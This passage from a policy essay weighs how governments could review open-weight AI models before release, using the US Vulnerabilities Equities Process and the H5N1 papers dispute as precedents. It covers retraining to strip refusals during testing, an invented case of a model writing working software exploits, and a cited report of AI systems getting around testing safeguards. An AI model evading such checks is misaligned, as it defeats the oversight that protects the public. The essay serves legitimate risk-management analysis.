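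A broad ban would be expensive for American companies. China's Commerce Ministry pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). These companies have an obvious interest in keeping access, but the savings are real. Reuters reports that the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese in October.

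Researchers need the weights to look for hidden flaws, so a ban that didn't exempt them would also make Chinese models harder to check. Security teams would lose a tool that doesn't refuse to analyse an attack.

The case for restriction is strongest where a hidden flaw could do the most damage, such as in weapons or power station controls. The government pays for many of these systems and can insist on knowing what is in them. A ban is hard to justify for a company that uses Qwen to answer questions about holiday rentals, because the danger is much smaller.

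Most other governments have fewer options. India can't limit Moonshot's supply of American chips, and sanctions from Kenya would hardly affect the company. These governments can control what their own ministries use, require labels and improve their defences. They may also have more to lose from a ban. Michael Schiffer writes in Just Security that most governments and universities will never be able to build a frontier model, and that many can't afford to rely entirely on expensive closed ones.

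## What procedure could a government use to decide each release?

Governments can do little about weights that are already public, so a government that backs a model needs a reliable way to decide before release. It could draw on two American precedents. US officials regularly choose whether to reveal flaws they have found in software, and officials have also had to advise whether journals should publish research on a more contagious flu virus.

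### Software flaws

When an American agency finds a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, who can then repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which "equities" means the interests of different agencies.

A board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides whether to keep a flaw secret or have it repaired. The Defense Department, the CIA and the Justice Department often have a use for a flaw that stays secret, while Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury and Energy have more reason to want it repaired. A White House official runs the process, and the NSA, an intelligence agency that looks for such flaws itself, provides the secretariat. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, agencies have five working days to claim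 an interest in a new flaw. If the members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials.

The board asks how many people use the software, how badly an attacker could hurt them and whether they would install a fix. It also asks how useful the flaw is to spies and police, and whether they have another way to get the same information. It considers the damage to American companies and to relations with other countries if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. The charter sets a presumption in favor of disclosure, and each year the board has to reconsider any flaw it has kept secret.

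The public record is thin. *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, says the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, 29 of them new and 10 reconsidered after being submitted in earlier years. The agencies don't collect figures on how many the makers then repaired. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that only Congress's intelligence committees receive the number of flaws submitted and the number that agencies left out through loopholes in the process. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the flaws the government disclosed.

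Ten of the disclosed flaws, a quarter of the total, were disclosed after reconsideration, which is the most encouraging part of this record. A government that withholds weights can also reconsider and release them later.

When a government discloses a software flaw, it normally tells the software's maker first, and the repair then removes the danger. Published weights, by contrast, reach everyone at once, and the model cannot be repaired afterward. For a model with dangerous abilities, a board should therefore reverse the VEP's presumption and withhold the weights unless there is a good reason to publish. The board would also face pressure to publish, because a ministry that has paid for a model usually wants to show it off, whereas agencies that find flaws often want to keep them secret.

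Secrets can also leak. According to press reports, the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before someone stole and published its attack tool in 2017. Criminals then used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A government that withholds a dangerous model must also guard the weights.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus rarely infects people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work. The teams had already sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature* when the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review them.

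The board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The U.S. government's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) said this advice was not binding and promised a secure way for people with a legitimate need to get the missing details. The editors agreed to consider cutting the details only if such a system existed.

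In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's methods and data after some corrections. The majority thought the revised papers would not directly enable misuse in the near term. Fouchier had explained that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and members feared that censorship would harm international cooperation on flu.

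The six who disagreed believed Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted its benefit, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly contagious strain before it had spread.

Practical problems seem to have mattered too. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) reports that officials had still not found a secure way to share the details when the board met in March. Without a secure way to share them, withholding the details from criminals also meant withholding them from most flu researchers.

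One of the six, Michael Osterholm, accused NIH officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the reversal they wanted. NIH replied that it had aimed for the most rigorous review possible, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012), published by Osterholm's research centre. Because NIH had paid for the research and helped organise the review, it could not easily dispel the suspicion, whoever was right.

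After the American decision, the Dutch government still insisted that Fouchier needed an export permit to send his paper to *Science*. He first said he would submit it without a permit, but then applied for one, and the government soon granted it. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

The case resembles a release of weights because nobody could have withdrawn the details after publication and because the review came very late. The board complained that reviewers should deal with such dangers early in a project, not when a paper is ready to print. For a model, that means reviewing the plan before training starts.

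But nobody can remove a single skill from finished weights as cleanly as an editor can remove a method from a paper while leaving its conclusions intact. Using a paper's methods also still takes a skilled reader with a laboratory, while a model can do some of the work or coach a beginner through it. A model is easier to judge in one respect, because testers can try it thousands of times before release, whereas the board could not test how the viruses would behave in people.

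Later in 2012 the board described four features of a flu study that might justify delaying its publication, leaving out details or limiting who can read it:

- it makes a virus more contagious or more harmful
- the harm could come soon
- vaccines and other defences are missing or inadequate
- someone could misuse the results with little extra information and easily available skills and equipment

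With small changes, these questions also work for model weights. The board did not require all four features, since one could be serious enough to decide the matter. It also admitted that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

### Who decides

A government should name the person or board that decides before anyone trains the model, and the ministry that pays for the model should not have a vote. The idea of a standing board whose members have opposing interests comes from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), and the H5N1 dispute shows why the sponsor should stay out of the decision. The board also needs the power to refuse a release, which the governments of France and India would have to write into their funding contracts.

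If the sponsor is kept off the board, the security agencies could capture it instead. They might withhold harmless models out of caution, or keep a useful one for themselves. Including members from the economy and foreign ministries would help, as would letting the sponsor argue its case and appeal to the cabinet. In Abu Dhabi, even a separate board might answer to the man who chairs the laboratory's parent council.

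### Testing and comparison

The board then needs tests by people who don't work for the sponsor. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.ai, recommends that auditors get full access to the weights and retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible. It warns against assuming that most criminals lack the skill to do this, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. It also recommends new tests after any material change to the model, such as Mistral's further training of Large 4 after the preview.

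*Beyond the Binary* suggests that a government's AI safety institute could work with its security agencies to design tests using secret information, then turn the results into advice other countries can use. Many governments have no such institute, and setting one up could cost too much. They could instead ask an ally to run the tests, if they trusted one with an unreleased model.

Comparing the model with those already public can reduce this expense. Under the framework, a model better than the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get much lighter checks. The government should therefore make a quick comparison before the full tests as well as after them.

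Comparing a model with those already available can also make its release look safer than it is. Before its release in 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so the release seemed to add little risk. But the best models were all within five points of the estimated score of human experts. The OECD tells of a "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk add up, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also raises it.

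A board can guard against this by also setting a fixed limit that doesn't move when competitors publish. The framework has "red lines" of this kind and would suspend the release of any model that crosses one. It would allow full release of models with broadly acceptable risk, and restricted or staged release of those in between.

### Limited access and notice abroad

For models in the middle group, the framework's example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai first had selected security partners test the model in controlled conditions, then gave a wider group access through its service, and released the weights last. Z.ai helped write the framework, so the example is partly self-promotion, but the order of release is sensible. In the United States, partners could send the flaws they found to Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse created in 2026 to coordinate the repair of flaws discovered by AI. The law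 firm Wiley describes it in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes two forms of access. Approved researchers could either download the weights under security rules like those of UK Biobank, a medical database, or use the model on the developer's machines without receiving the weights. The second is safer because a single leaked copy of the weights would amount to publishing them. Both need staff, computers and monitoring for as long as they last. The H5N1 case suggests setting up the system before a dangerous model exists, since American officials failed to create one in the months they had.

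Delay is the main objection to limited access. Schools and companies have to wait for the model, and a foreign developer may publish an equally capable one first. The board should therefore set an end date for limited access and extend it only with a stated reason.

During this period the government should also tell other governments about the coming release. Fouchier's Dutch permit showed that two governments may have a say over the same publication, and the NSABB urged American officials to involve other countries while still writing the American rules. Signatories of the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, and saw value in governments alerting one another to signs of serious harm.

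Warning other countries about a model can itself be dangerous. If a government tells a rival that its new model can hack into power stations, the rival learns what to build or steal. The government could instead send everyone a short, general notice and let only trusted partners test the model through a service. Other countries could object to the release but not veto it, since few governments would accept a foreign veto over a national project.

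### Published reasons and monitoring

The NSABB published its vote and the arguments on both sides so outsiders could judge them, whereas the VEP publishes little more than a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that European rules already ask companies to explain in a report why they went ahead with a model. A government could hold itself to the same standard. Its statement should name the people who decided, the kinds of tests they used and the public models they compared. Any findings that would help attackers belong in a secret annex that a parliamentary committee can read.

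The framework suggests tracking a model after release by watching public websites for modified versions, looking for patterns of abuse on similar closed services, and putting hidden marks in the weights so that investigators can trace copies. People can remove the marks, and monitoring can't reverse a bad decision, but it can warn defenders and improve the next decision. Similarly, the American agencies can't learn much from disclosing software flaws if they don't know which flaws the makers repaired.

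### One model, two decisions

Suppose a science ministry has paid for a large model and announced a launch date. Testers ask the model to write attacks on 50 known flaws in common software. At first it refuses many requests and produces working attacks on 14 of the flaws. After the testers retrain it to stop refusing, it produces working attacks on 30. These numbers are invented.

| Step | An equal open model exists | No equal open model exists |
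|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Board agrees with the ministry | Board overrules the ministry's launch date |
| Testing, after retraining | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Best public model, also retrained | 31 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Limited access | None | Three months for selected defenders |
| Notice abroad | One week, no objections | Another government asks for more time |
| Public reason | Little added risk | Hospitals still exposed |
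| Monitoring | Modified copies of the model | Leaks, and new foreign models |
| Result | Publish after five weeks | Withhold, decide again in six months |

In the first case, criminals can already download a model that attacks nearly all the same flaws at about the same cost. This comparison is enough to decide the release, provided that the model is below the board's fixed limit. The other steps take five weeks and do not change the decision.

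In the second case, publication would let criminals attack 18 more of the flaws. A test without retraining would have missed this, because the model scored 14 before retraining, close to the public model's 12. The separate decision-maker also matters, because the ministry would probably have kept to its launch date.

During the three months of limited access, software makers repair 13 of the 18 flaws and most users install the updates. The other five are in hospital equipment that is hard to update. The board might have accepted that risk for its own few hospitals, but a foreign government responds to the notice by saying it has thousands of the same machines and needs six months to replace them. If the makers had repaired all 18 flaws, or if nobody had notified foreign governments, the board might have published the weights.

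Repairing these flaws would not stop the model from finding others, so before any release the testers should try it on software that defenders have already checked with the same model. The board should also repeat the comparison. If a foreign company publishes an equal model after four months, the two cases become much alike, and withholding the weights would no longer help the hospitals much.

### Proposals for joint rules

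A board in one country can't stop another country from releasing a model with the same abilities, so several groups of governments have proposed common rules. Early statements did little to address dangerous models. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the declaration from the February 2025 Paris AI summit had 64 signatories and supported open-source AI, but did not deal separately with the most advanced systems. The United States and Britain did not sign it.

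In July 2026, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, backed open-source models with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Having both countries sign is useful, but the phrase is so vague that it would permit almost any release.

A stronger proposal came in September from leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) justified it by citing AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories want mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts and common standards. They also want UN members to consider a new body that would check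 compliance and call governments together when AI abilities cross agreed thresholds. Supporters included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository for tests and results. The governments also recognised that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

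In the declaration, developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of openness, but they don't promise to withhold any model. This wording probably made it easier for Mistral to sign, since the company had published Large 4 less than two weeks earlier.

Much of the industry opposes stricter rules. In July, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open weights (Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026)). They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. Many of them sell or use open models, or the chips that run them.

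Advance notice would be the easiest rule for governments to share, because they could warn each other without agreeing on how much danger to accept. Common tests would be the next easiest, and they would let a small country rely on a larger one's results. A shared limit on release is much harder, especially without the United States and China, whose companies publish the most capable open models.

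Hugging Face also signed the Paris Declaration, and developers in both countries publish their weights on its website. The company could ask anyone uploading a very large model to include the results of a misuse review, though the declaration doesn't require this.
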